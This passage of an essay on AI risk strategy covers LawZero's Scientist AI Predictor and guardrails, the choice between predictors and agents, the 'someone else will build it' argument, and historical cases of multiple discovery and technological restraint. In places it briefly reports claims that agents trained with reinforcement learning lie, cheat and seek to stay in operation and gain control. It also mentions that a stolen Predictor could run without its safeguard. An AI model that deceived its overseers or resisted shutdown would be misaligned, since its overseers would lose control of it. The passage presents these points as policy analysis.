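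The 2026 theorem excludes deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built on the Predictor. LawZero writes that its training produces neither a sycophant nor a schemer, but not "a saint" either. LawZero illustrates a safeguard with a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor privately estimates a 55% chance that they would, then a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the surrounding software withholds the answer. Anyone who stole or copied the Predictor could leave out this safeguard because it is in the surrounding software.

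Defenders can reply that an agent built this way would still be safer than today's agents, because its goal would be written in code that auditors can read and its estimates would come from a component with no goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails attached, could be a starting point for safe agents. They add that a safe agentic superintelligence might be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue one, since treaties cannot remove that threat entirely. This reply is reasonable for a developer who wants the safeguards, but it also means that the programme may end in agents, so its benefit depends on what people accomplish before then.

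### Careless users and commercial pressure

Hubinger and colleagues worry more about imitation. They expect other teams to copy a successful method of training predictors, because nobody wants to spend heavily on an untested alternative, but those teams may not use the predictors as carefully. Trying a reckless prompt costs far less than training a model, so one team's careful use does little to restrain the next. Even someone on the careful team might ask the model to predict stock prices for their planned retirement date and receive a manipulative answer. A military might ask for weapon designs from a world in which war had prevented advanced AI.

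They propose that the leading developers keep their models secure and quickly do something that changes the situation, such as greatly advancing safety research or persuading rivals to slow down. They admit this is a lot to ask. It requires a lead over other teams, discipline inside the leading team, and a safe and powerful use for the predictor, all at once.

Commercial pressure works against building predictive models instead of agents. Bengio acknowledged that most leading labs still bet on autonomous agents, under pressure for immediate profits and lower costs, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). Customers who want software written or a trip booked need a system that can act. LawZero started with $40 million, a tiny fraction of what the industry invests each year.

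LawZero plans to sell to the companies that build agents. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that the nonprofit, then with about 40 staff, wanted to start with a guardrail that attaches to other firms' models and had not settled on a final product. There may be demand for a guardrail because major insurers have been reluctant to cover losses caused by AI, which gives companies a reason to pay for protection. LawZero also claims that accuracy and safety reinforce each other in its design, so customers would not have to give up quality.

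But using a predictor as a guardrail changes the argument for the project. It puts predictors alongside agents rather than ahead of them, and a company that trusts its guardrail may release a stronger agent sooner. Bengio also told reporters that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, which means training it on the same scale as the leading models, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. At that scale the project would be frontier development, and its Predictor would be worth stealing. The guardrail would also not be enough by itself. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system, where independent checks and operational controls back up the Predictor's forecasts, for example when an agent proposes to install a software patch.

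### Prediction and agency in 2026

The plan to build predictive models before agents assumed that the field had not yet committed to agents. In 2023 that was still partly true. Hubinger and colleagues thought the language models of the time could plausibly be described as predictive models, even when prompted to reason step by step. They were less sure about models trained further on human ratings.

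Developers have since added much more of that further training. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes how they now make their most advanced models. They still start by pretraining the model on human writing. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that scores well more likely, to improve the model's private reasoning on problems with checkable answers, to teach it to complete tasks with software tools and other people, and to make it behave in ways that human raters approve of. Bengio argues that this produces systems that select actions for their effects, and that staying in operation and gaining control are useful steps towards almost any goal. He offers these as hypotheses about the misbehaviour of 2026, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

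A researcher who improves pretraining in 2026 also improves agents, perhaps months later, because the companies funding the work have a strong incentive to use the results in agent training.

Because capable agents already exist, "predictors first" could now mean that at each new level of capability, developers build a non-agentic system, use it for testing and monitoring, and only then train an agent of the same strength. The Scientist AI programme fits this version better than ordinary language modelling does, because its training differs from the start. That difference also makes it harder for the programme to build on the huge investment in ordinary models, although its short-term plan is to adapt them.

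### A worked comparison of project, race and pause

Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to join a project on non-agentic predictors. All the figures in this example are invented. The risk of existential catastrophe is 40% if the field goes straight to stronger agents, 25% if it builds strong predictors first, and 10% under a mutual pause. The project has a 5% chance of moving the field to predictors when it would not otherwise have moved. It brings dangerous systems forward by three days, and each day adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, as estimated earlier. It also lowers the chance of a pause by one percentage point, because it makes continued development look safer.

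- Moving the field: 5% × (40 − 25) = 0.75 points gained
- Acceleration: 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 points lost
- Less chance of a pause: 1% × (40 − 10) = 0.3 points lost

The project lowers total risk by 0.15 points if it lowers the chance of a pause by one point. If it lowers that chance by two points, the risk added by making a pause less likely doubles, and the project raises total risk by 0.15 points. Total risk doesn't change if the chance of a pause falls by 1.5 points. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a 0.15-point change in risk would equal about 12 million expected deaths.

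The calculation uses the expected course of events as its baseline. Compared with a mutual pause, as in Carlsmith's example, even complete success looks bad, because it leaves a 25% risk, 15 points higher than the 10% risk under a pause. However, turning down the job does not bring about a pause, but it does free the researcher's time. If they could instead raise the chance of a pause by half a percentage point, that would also be worth 0.15 points.

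The calculation assumes that a pause was already unlikely. If the chance of a pause were 20%, the project would matter only in the other 80% of cases, and the net gain with a one-point fall in that chance would drop from 0.15 to about 0.06 points.

The next table shows the net reduction in risk under other assumptions, with acceleration still adding 0.3 points of risk. A minus sign means the project raises the risk.

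| Chance of moving the field | Pause one point more likely | No effect on a pause | One point less likely | Two points less likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.15 | −0.15 | −0.45 | −0.75 |
| 5% | +0.75 | +0.45 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| 20% | +3.0 | +2.7 | +2.4 | +2.1 |

A large chance of moving the field outweighs everything else in the table. But the columns and rows are not independent in practice, because a project influential enough to redirect the whole field would probably also have a larger effect on a pause, for better or worse.

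### What decides the sign

The value of moving the field depends on how long it takes someone to turn the new predictors into agents. Suppose the 25% is an average of a 15% risk if nobody does so quickly and a 35% risk if somebody does, with even odds of each. If the odds of quick conversion are really 80%, the average is 31%, the gain falls from 0.75 to 0.45 percentage points, and the project raises total risk by 0.15 points with nothing else changed. Researchers could study this directly by giving a team a predictor and measuring how much time and computing it takes to build an agent of comparable strength, with and without the safeguards in place.

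The 5% is harder to estimate, but it should become less of a guess after 2027. If a guardrail trained LawZero's way catches harmful actions that an ordinary language model misses, and leading developers adopt it, the chance of changing the field is higher than it looks today. If the guardrail does no better, that would suggest the chance is lower. Adopting it only as a guardrail should count for less than 15 points, since the agents would still be in use.

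How much a project accelerates AI depends mainly on what it shares and with whom. A new way to train a Predictor on records of claims may do little for agents, but a general improvement in pretraining would help them almost at once. A project that shares a general improvement gains close to nothing from moving the field, so its net effect on safety is negative unless it brings some other safety benefit or makes a pause more likely.

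It is unclear whether the project would make a pause more or less likely. A credible safe alternative could reassure governments that development can go on, and companies could cite it when they resist limits. It could also make limits on agents easier to accept, because a country that restricted them would keep a tool for science and medicine. If that raised the chance of a halt to agents by one point, the project's net benefit would be 0.75 points. What advocates say in public about their predictors probably affects the chance of a pause more than the technical work does, since they can present a predictor either as a reason to stop building stronger agents or as the reason no pause is necessary.

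## The argument that someone else will build it

The researcher who weighed up the predictor project took everyone else's plans as given. Many people who work on a dangerous technology go further and argue that, since others will carry on regardless, their own work adds nothing to the danger. In steps, the argument runs:

1. If I don't build this system, someone else will.
2. So the system, and any harm it does, will come about whatever I choose.
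3. A harm counts against my choice only if a different choice would have prevented it.
4. So the harm gives me no reason to refuse.

People often add that they would build it more safely than whoever took their place. They are then claiming that building it themselves would reduce the risk, not only that abstaining would make no difference.

In his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Polish edition 2003, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*), the philosopher Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if his country did no such research, but he knows somebody else will do it if he refuses. Glover points out that the same reasoning would excuse a hired killer or a concentration camp guard, because someone will always take those jobs. Most people would reject the excuse in those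 cases, but Glover finds it very hard to refute for anyone who judges choices by their consequences.

### Three claims in one

"Someone else will build it" can mean that somebody will build the system eventually, just as soon, or just as safely. The argument needs all three, but people usually give evidence only for the first.

Suppose a lab offers an engineer, Ruth, the job of running the pretraining of its next model. If she declines, the lab will hire the runner-up and build the model anyway. But the runner-up needs time to learn the lab's systems, so the whole field reaches the same capability five days later than it would have with Ruth. At 0.1 percentage points of risk per day, the late rate estimated earlier, the delay lowers the risk by 0.5 points. The runner-up is also slightly less careful, which adds 0.2 points. Ruth's refusal therefore lowers the risk by 0.3 points.

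The table shows how her refusal would change the risk under other invented assumptions. A minus sign means that refusing makes the world safer.

| Delay to the field | Replacement equally careful | Slightly less careful | Much less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Half a day | −0.05 | +0.15 | +0.95 |
| 5 days | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| 30 days | −3.0 | −2.8 | −2.0 |

For a single hire, half a day is more realistic than five, since Christiano estimated that several years of his own influential work made a difference of a few days. The bottom row better fits a leading lab, although a reckless replacement for a whole lab could also add far more than one point of risk. So the claim that somebody will build it just as soon is usually stronger coming from an engineer than from a leading lab. The result also depends on how much each day of delay reduces risk. For someone who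 starts from a 10% risk, 0.03 points a day is a suitable figure, so a five-day delay reduces risk by only 0.15 points, and Ruth should take the job if the runner-up is slightly less careful.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom conjectures that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This "technological completion conjecture" supports the claim that someone will eventually build advanced AI, but leaves open when that will happen and who will do it first.

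Bostrom also noticed that scientists use the inevitability argument selectively. When a policymaker proposes cutting funding for a risky field, researchers often object that the cut is futile because others will do the work. They rarely call a funding increase futile for the same reason. Self-interest is one explanation. A country might also reasonably want the local benefits of research that will happen somewhere anyway, but that defends the funding on grounds other than safety.

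### When the harm would happen anyway

Now suppose the runner-up would work exactly as fast and as carefully as Ruth. The model and its dangers would be the same whoever took the job, so the first two steps of the argument are true. Whether she has a reason to refuse then depends on the third step.

Glover accepts something close to the third step, but he thinks people apply it too narrowly. Even if the weapons research goes ahead either way, a scientist's choice can affect other things. If he refuses the job, he can look for a more useful project, whereas the person who takes his place may not care whether his work is useful. His refusal may also lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues who respect him, and it lets him campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job intending to work slowly, he has to keep up a constant pretence, and he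 may find it hard to confine the dishonesty to one part of his life. Glover concedes that these considerations may not outweigh the benefits of the job, particularly for someone with a large family, little influence and no other prospects.

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) sharpens the point about alternatives with an example. A hundred miners will drown unless four people stand on a platform that works a lift. Four rescuers are already available, and you could either join them or save ten other people alone. If you joined them, you might claim a fifth of the credit, or 20 lives, but the ten others would die unnecessarily. Parfit concludes that you should count only what happens because of your choice. By that rule Ruth, who is perfectly replaceable, does neither harm nor good by taking the job. If she would be harder to replace on some other project, the replaceability argument gives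 her a reason to work on that project instead.

Being replaceable is a different problem from having an effect that seems too small to matter. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, discusses the second problem using factory-farmed chickens, where one purchase seems to change nothing because shops order in bulk. As *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) summarises his answer, if one purchase in every N triggers an order for N more birds, each buyer has a 1/N chance of causing N deaths, which is one death on average. The same holds for AI. If a lab releases models once a quarter, and Ruth's absence has a 1-in-90 chance of making it miss the date and wait another 90 days, the expected delay is still one day.

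In a 2012 reply, the philosopher Julia Nefsky objected that some harms have no single step that triggers them, because each step is too small for anyone to notice. This is a serious problem for harms such as pain or a hazy sky, where a difference nobody can perceive may be no difference at all. It matters less for existential risk, because the chance of a catastrophe can rise by a thousandth of a percentage point without anyone noticing.

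Kagan's argument works when people don't know whether their act will make a difference. If Ruth knows that the runner-up would replace her exactly, the argument gives her no reason to refuse. Pinkert (2015), in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, reports that Kagan accepts this result and considers such cases rare. Pinkert thinks they are common in markets. A warlord who wants a fixed number of weapons will buy them from one dealer if another refuses, and a lab with a fixed number of posts will similarly hire someone else if one candidate refuses.

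Parfit rejects the third step for some of these cases. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shooter changed whether he died, yet both did wrong. Parfit explains that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. This principle fits several labs that are all training dangerous models better than it fits Ruth, since the runner-up who would replace her has not yet done anything.

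Bernard Williams raises a different objection to the third step in his half of Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism For and Against*. He imagines George, a chemist with small children and poor health who can't find work. An older colleague offers George a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good they do overall, would say that George should obviously accept. Williams thinks that answer is wrong. He argues that each person is specially responsible for what he does himself, and that George cannot treat a conviction central to his life as one preference to weigh against everybody else's. On this view Ruth may refuse even if refusing changes nothing, provided that her opposition to the work is just as central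 to her life.

Williams does not think that integrity always wins. In his other example, a traveller named Jim can save 19 prisoners by shooting a twentieth, whom soldiers would otherwise kill with the rest. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right in that case. An existential catastrophe involves far more lives, which favours counting consequences. But Williams also asks how much it matters that Jim's prisoners are actual people standing in front of him. The victims of a future AI system are hypothetical. Glover objects that someone who lets others die to keep his own hands clean gives too much weight to himself. He adds that we can admire a person who acts on such a principle and still think the decision mistaken.

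### When every lab waits for the others

Whole labs use the argument too, and whether it is true then depends partly on how many of them believe it. Suppose three labs are building dangerous systems, and the risk of catastrophe is 40%. If one careful lab stops alone, the others continue with less caution and the risk rises to 42%. If all three stop, it falls to 10%. Each lab can truthfully say that stopping alone would not help, even though stopping together would cut the risk by three quarters.

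Let q be the chance that both rivals stop. If one lab stops, the risk is 42 − 32q percent, against 40% if it continues, so stopping is safer when q is above 6.25%. If the rivals decide independently, each has to be more than 25% likely to stop, or more than 50% likely if there are five labs instead of three. With three labs, the labs' beliefs about each other are self-fulfilling. If every lab thinks its rivals are less than 25% likely to stop, they all continue, and if every lab thinks the figure is higher, they all stop.

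J. J. C. Smart, who defends utilitarianism in the other half of the book, saw this circularity in a wartime example. The government asks everyone in England to heat their homes to only 50°F, and a Frenchman living there reasons that one warm house will do no harm. Smart agrees, as long as almost nobody else reasons the same way. If everyone did, nobody could decide without first knowing what the others would decide. Smart's solution is for each person to disobey with a small probability, which is best when a few exceptions do no harm. If one unsafe system could cause a catastrophe, that probability should be close to zero.

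In Pinkert's version, two factories on a river employ 100 people each, and the waste from either is enough to ruin a fishing community of 100. If both pollute, 200 people keep their livelihoods. If one turns clean alone, its costs put it out of business while the other still kills the fish, so only 100 people keep theirs. If both turn clean, all 300 keep theirs. Each owner knows for certain that the other would keep polluting whatever happened, so each, judged individually, does the best they can. Pinkert faults their unwillingness to cooperate, and adds a requirement that people also be ready to act well if others did.

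For a lab, that means being ready to stop if its rivals stop. Rivals can't see this readiness unless the lab declares it, and a declaration is easy to make. Parfit describes a stronger form, a conditional agreement in which each party promises to act if everyone else makes the same promise. Nobody is bound until all have joined, so a party whose only doubt is whether the others will join risks nothing by promising. He thinks unanimity is hard to reach in large groups, but few organisations can train the most advanced models. The parties also need an obvious place to stop. Smart cites work on coordination in which two parachutists who have lost each other both head for the only bridge on the map. A limit tied to a well-known model or a round figure for training compute could serve the same purpose.

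Some people deny that labs face this kind of trap. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher) did so in comments on Sharpe (2025), *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, an essay against treating human-level AI as inevitable. He argued that an extinction would kill the people who build AI along with everyone else, and that higher incomes and medical advances would also be widely shared. Each lab would then already face most of the relevant harms and benefits, and the labs would differ mainly in how dangerous they think AI is. But Katja Grace observed in a 2023 essay for TIME that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people, while it can matter a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame or money.

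Grace also disputes the arms-race model that people usually use to argue that rivals won't stop. In an ordinary arms race one side can win, but in AI the winner may be the AI itself, so hurrying can be a mistake even when rivals hurry. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by walking carefully, but one person runs because he expects to run more carefully than Bob, who might run too. Her conclusion depends on how much safety a slower pace buys, how much one party's safety work protects the others, and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster. She doesn't estimate these factors, so her essay shows only that AI development need not be an arms race.

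Rivals may also change their pace in response. Larks, another commenter on Sharpe's essay, argued that a pause by one country could help because the other might use its bigger lead to be more careful, feel less pressure and pause too, or slow down because it had been copying the leader's models. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, thought the first two less likely. He partly accepted the third, but expected the gap between the countries to close anyway, leaving the leader less room for caution at the most dangerous stage. Neither gave figures, but both thought a pause could affect what rivals do.

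### One policy for everyone in the same position

Glover finds it unhelpful to answer "it makes no difference if I do it" with the common reply of asking what would happen if everyone did it. If the description of the act includes everything relevant, such as the fact that a replacement is waiting, this test gives the same answer as asking about the act alone. If the description leaves out what others are doing, following the test can be disastrous. A country that disarms because universal disarmament would be best may be the only one to disarm, and its enemies may destroy it. Smart similarly objects that "everyone does it" and "nobody does it" are not the only possibilities, because usually some people do it and some don't.

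A better version applies only to people whose decisions are likely to match. Suppose ten other engineers have the same training as Ruth, have read the same arguments and face the same offer. If she refuses, that is evidence that some of them will too. If each of them is 20 percentage points more likely to refuse when she does, her refusal comes with two extra refusals on average, so she might weigh the effect of three refusals rather than one. She would then be treating her choice as a policy for everybody in her position.

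The standard objection is that Ruth's choice does not control what the other engineers do. Her refusal only gives her evidence about their choices, just as a cough may be a sign of a cold without causing one. Decision theorists disagree about whether such evidence should count. Ruth can avoid the dispute by refusing publicly and giving her reasons, since colleagues who hear them may change their minds. Glover calls the larger effects of this kind spirals. For example, when people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. He warns that people usually cannot tell in advance where a spiral will start or how fast it will run.

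Thinking about a shared policy can also count against refusing. Safety arguments mostly persuade careful people. If all of them refuse, the lab will hire people who weren't persuaded, and these replacements may be worse than one would expect from a single refusal. So Ruth should ask what would happen if everyone likely to be persuaded refused, rather than everyone in the field. If that would delay the lab by months, refusing is probably a good policy, but if those people are only a tenth of the applicants, the lab may become less cautious with hardly any delay.

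### The most optimistic party decides

Conjecture's point that the most optimistic group tends to decide for everyone follows from a general argument in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. Suppose several well-meaning parties can each take a step alone, and each estimates whether it would do more good than harm. If one overestimates the benefit enough, it will act, even when the average estimate is correct and unfavourable. The more parties there are, the more likely it is that one will make this mistake.

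Suppose a step in AI development is harmful, and each party's estimate of its value is typically off by about as much as the harm itself. Each party then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the step beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one party acts is 58% with five parties and 97% with twenty. Matthew Barnett's picture of labs that differ only in their estimates is therefore not very reassuring, because the lab with the most optimistic estimate would set the pace.

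The unilateralist's curse supports the claim that someone will act but weakens the case for being the one who does. A lab that alone favours a step should ask what it would believe if it learned that all the others had considered the step and declined. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend sharing evidence with the other parties, correcting one's estimate for the curse as a careful bidder does in an auction, or deferring to the group, for instance by majority vote. This advice suits decisions about publishing a method or crossing a capability threshold for the first time. It matters much less once others have taken the step, because abstaining can no longer prevent it.

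A mutual pause has the same weakness if any member can leave at will. With five members, each with a 16% chance of wrongly deciding it is safe to resume, the chance that the pause ends too early is again 58%. Requiring a majority decision to resume would lower the chance to about 3%.

### When the argument succeeds

The argument can still justify taking a dangerous job. If the runner-up would replace Ruth at once and be much less careful, her refusal adds a percentage point of risk in the table above. If she cares about the outcome, she has a strong reason to accept unless she has a better use for her time. George's older colleague is alarmed by the other candidate's zeal, which is partly why he offers George the job. Williams's objection leaves room for George to refuse, but it does not show that the world would be better if he did.

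The justification applies only to a job that somebody will fill anyway and that gives the careful person real control over safety, though people often claim more for it. It doesn't extend to creating new jobs, raising money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere or founding another competitor. It also weakens if the job changes the person who takes it. Someone who joined to restrain the work may come to depend on the salary or adopt colleagues' views, and will then resemble the person who would otherwise have been hired more each year.

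Bostrom discusses related arguments that he calls second-guessing, in which people support something dangerous because they expect others to react well to it. One version starts from the premise that a technology is very risky and needs long preparation. Society will take the technology seriously enough to prepare only once a large effort to build it is under way. An effort that starts early will also move slowly, because the supporting technology is still primitive. So people worried about the technology should start building it now. Every step relies on a guess about how other people will behave. Bostrom adds that if everyone tried to outwit each other this way, it would become harder to know what anyone really thought, or to trust them. His point applies to someone who publicly calls AI inevitable to win support for a careful lab, since the statement also discourages people who might have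 organised a pause.

### Tests for a claim of inevitability

Anyone who relies on the claim that others will build the same system should be able to answer these questions:

1. Who would build it? A plausible replacement has the money, chips, skill and motive, and is more than a vague reference to competitors.
2. How much later would it arrive? The answer should be a length of time, because "eventually" may leave years for preparation.
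3. How much less safe would it be? The evidence should come from safeguards and incidents that outsiders can examine.
4. Does the replacement depend on the speaker? A rival that copies the speaker's methods, or hurries because the speaker does, might be slower without them.
5. Does the same discount apply to the benefits? If others would also have made the safety discoveries, the speaker can't claim those in full.
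6. Would the claim survive if everyone who uses it stopped at once? If the only likely builders are the labs that cite one another, what they need is an agreement.
7. Would the speaker stop if the others did, and have they told the others? Parfit holds that someone who could persuade a group to act better together ought to do so.
8. What evidence would show that the claim was false? If neither a rival's slowdown nor a broken forecast would count, it is an article of faith.
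9. Would the speaker accept the claim as a reason for cutting their own budget? If others will do the work anyway, a cut should cost the world very little.

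## What history shows about inevitable technologies

People who say that a rival will build the same system usually assume that any useful technology gets built soon after it becomes possible. Much of the evidence for this comes from races that ended almost in a tie. In 1876, Alexander Graham Bell beat Elisha Gray to the patent office with the telephone by a few hours, as (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts. If Bell had given up, the telephone would have arrived at almost the same time.

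### Discoveries that several people made

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They had searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901, according to Kelly (2010). At least six men claimed credit for applying electricity to the railway, and Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. They concluded that inventions are inevitable once their preconditions exist and do not depend on any single inventor, according to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*

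In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", so that a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished. Other scientists later made the same discoveries without knowing of his work. The idea of multiple discovery also arose repeatedly. Merton (1963) noted that scientists, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all been pointing out such cases for a century and a half.

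Later surveys of inventions mostly agree. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley reports that almost all of several hundred significant technologies were invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time, and that the exceptions often began with an accident or a botched experiment. The engineer and writer Brian Potter examined how long each of 166 inventions had been possible before somebody made it. For most, the wait was not long, according to extracts in (Roughly) Daily.

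Lists of discoveries that several people made independently leave out those that only one person made and those that nobody made. Suppose that each possible discovery attracts one successful discoverer on average, and that chance alone decides how many each one gets. Then 26% of possible discoveries would have two or more discoverers, 37% would have exactly one, and 37% would have none. A historian who studied only the 26% could conclude that progress was inevitable, even though more than a third of possible discoveries were never made.

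Real discoveries are spread far less evenly than the chance model predicts. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, took 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced an older paper as the standard reference on its problem, and counted how many had displaced the same one. A few older papers had many successors. Merton's own 264 cases and two other collections showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues still think Merton was right about inevitability, but their method doesn't establish that the successors were independent. For example, they credit the 1953 discovery of the double helix separately to Watson and Crick and to Franklin and Gosling, although Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's results.

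### How long the world waits when one team drops out

Someone deciding whether to leave a project needs to know how long leaving would delay the result. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured this kind of delay in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to upload each structure to a shared database before publication, and the database keeps it secret until release, usually two to six months later. If two teams both uploaded a structure of the same protein before either one became public, neither had copied the other's result, and the losing team would have come first if the winner had not existed.

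Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. In one of them, a team at the University of California, Irvine, released the structure of an enzyme complex two months before a team at Leiden University. If the Irvine team had given up, biologists would have waited two more months. Runners-up that had collected their data but not finished when they lost took 1.4 years longer to upload their structures than teams that lost at the very end, partly because they widened their projects after learning that they had lost.

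Only about 5% of projects were in a late-stage race. For the rest, no rival was only months behind. Yet the biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed put the chance that a rival would beat them between submission and publication at 27%, when the real figure was 3%. In a companion study, Hill and Stein found evidence that competition to publish first makes scientists rush and do poorer work. An AI lab that overestimates how close its rivals are could also rush and do poorer work, with more at stake.

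Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* compares this result with others. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. The US patent office ruled on 1,329 disputes between rival inventors from 1998 to 2014, compared with some 6.3 million successful applications, or about 0.02%. Bikard built the largest modern collection of twin discoveries by finding 10,927 pairs of papers that later authors habitually cite side by side, on the theory that such papers contain the same idea. The pairs are useful for studying what happens to twin discoveries, but they are weak evidence of how common twins are because his method only catches well-cited papers.

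Clancy calculates that if the chance of somebody else making a dropped discovery is 2 to 3% a year, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody will have made it after 20 years. The calculation assumes a constant rate and treats all ideas alike, but important problems draw more people. Protein structures that teams raced to solve collected 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the others. If the yearly chance for an important idea is 10%, the chance that nobody finds it in 20 years falls to 12%, though the typical wait is still between six and seven years.

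Wars have provided a cruder test by separating scientists who would normally read each other's work. During the First World War, the share of citations to enemy work fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a problem that nobody he asked in America could solve, then learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

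Clancy concludes that when people can see an idea will matter, plenty of others would find it if its discoverer didn't, but an idea whose importance becomes clear only afterwards may have no one else to find it. AI has both kinds. Training a larger model on more data is an obvious next step that several labs are always preparing to take, whereas chain-of-thought prompting stayed obscure for a few years after its discovery. So the excuse that someone else would have done it is strongest for routine work on the next model and weakest for an original idea, although the original idea may do more to speed up the field.

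### Technologies that people held back

The opposing argument starts with technologies that people could have built but didn't. Katja Grace argues in the AI Impacts essay on slowing down AI that economic forces are weaker than people think. Penicillin and strep A vaccines were both delayed for a decade or more without a treaty. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. US regulators blocked human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

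Korzekwa's *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023) draws lessons from three cases that his colleague Jeffrey Heninger studied. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might bring benefits of $1 to 10 trillion a year for a thousandth of that amount, yet climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented even experiments. Many countries have restricted nuclear power at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year. Drug companies rarely infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine, though doing so might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month sooner.

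Korzekwa acknowledges the main weakness of these cases, which is that the enormous benefits would have gone to society at large, and it is unclear how much any one company or government could have kept. The cases are therefore weak evidence about AI, whose makers expect to keep a good deal of the profit. They also differ in whether the whole world held back. Italy banned nuclear power while France built reactors, so Italian restraint did little to delay the technology. Restraint on cooling the planet was close to worldwide, but it depended on a few people. After Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

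Counts of past restraint are biased in the opposite direction from lists of inventions. Few people have heard of the weapons that governments planned and dropped, such as Edward Teller's idea for a 10-gigaton bomb, but the ones they built are well known. It is also often hard to tell restraint from a sensible judgment that something would not work or would cost too much. Four better-documented cases show more clearly who stopped and why.

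### Three halts and a failure

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one species into another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest kinds of splicing, and as far as anyone knows, they did. The halt lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with rules that matched precautions to each experiment's danger and still prohibited a few experiments. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976 and relaxed them a few years later because the feared harms had not appeared.

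This is the best precedent for a short pause that ends when researchers agree on precautions, but it had unusual advantages. The field was small, most of its members depended on the same funders and journals, and almost nobody was selling anything yet. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide mechanism for pausing AI training, argues that voluntary measures will not be enough for frontier AI because the economic and political rewards for ignoring them are too great.

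Human reproductive cloning has been on hold for much longer. Scottish scientists announced Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997, and nearly 30 years later there is no verified case of a cloned baby. Many countries passed bans, but the United States never passed a federal one, and the United Nations managed only a non-binding declaration. Disgust and medical danger were much of the reason for the restraint. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and a doctor who tried the same with women would have visibly caused miscarriages and probably sick children within months. There was also little to gain, since a clone takes as long to grow up as any other child. The related norm against editing the genes of babies was weaker. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it, and a court sent him to prison the next year. One violation in decades is a great success for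 a medical norm, but the same record would be a failure for AI if a single system could cause a global catastrophe, a difference that Korzekwa also stresses.

Most of the countries that held back from nuclear weapons did not yet have any. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Governments started or considered more than 30 weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and took them apart around 1990. Since 1970 a treaty has committed nearly every country without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, in most cases under inspection. Many governments also held back because they relied on American protection or feared losing American help. The treaty remains in force, though North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

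The countries that already had the bomb kept building more, and together they held about 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. The scientists of the Manhattan Project had built the first bomb largely because they feared that Germany would get there first. By late 1944 it was clear that the German effort was small and far behind, but Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project for that reason. This is probably the most consequential case of people overestimating a rival, and discovering the mistake hardly slowed the work.

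*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that stopping a new technology is much easier than stopping the spread of an existing one, because many countries can copy a technology but few are good at innovation. On that view, limiting nuclear weapons to nine countries was the harder kind of task, and halting frontier AI development, most of which happens at a few firms in two countries, should be easier than controlling models that already exist.

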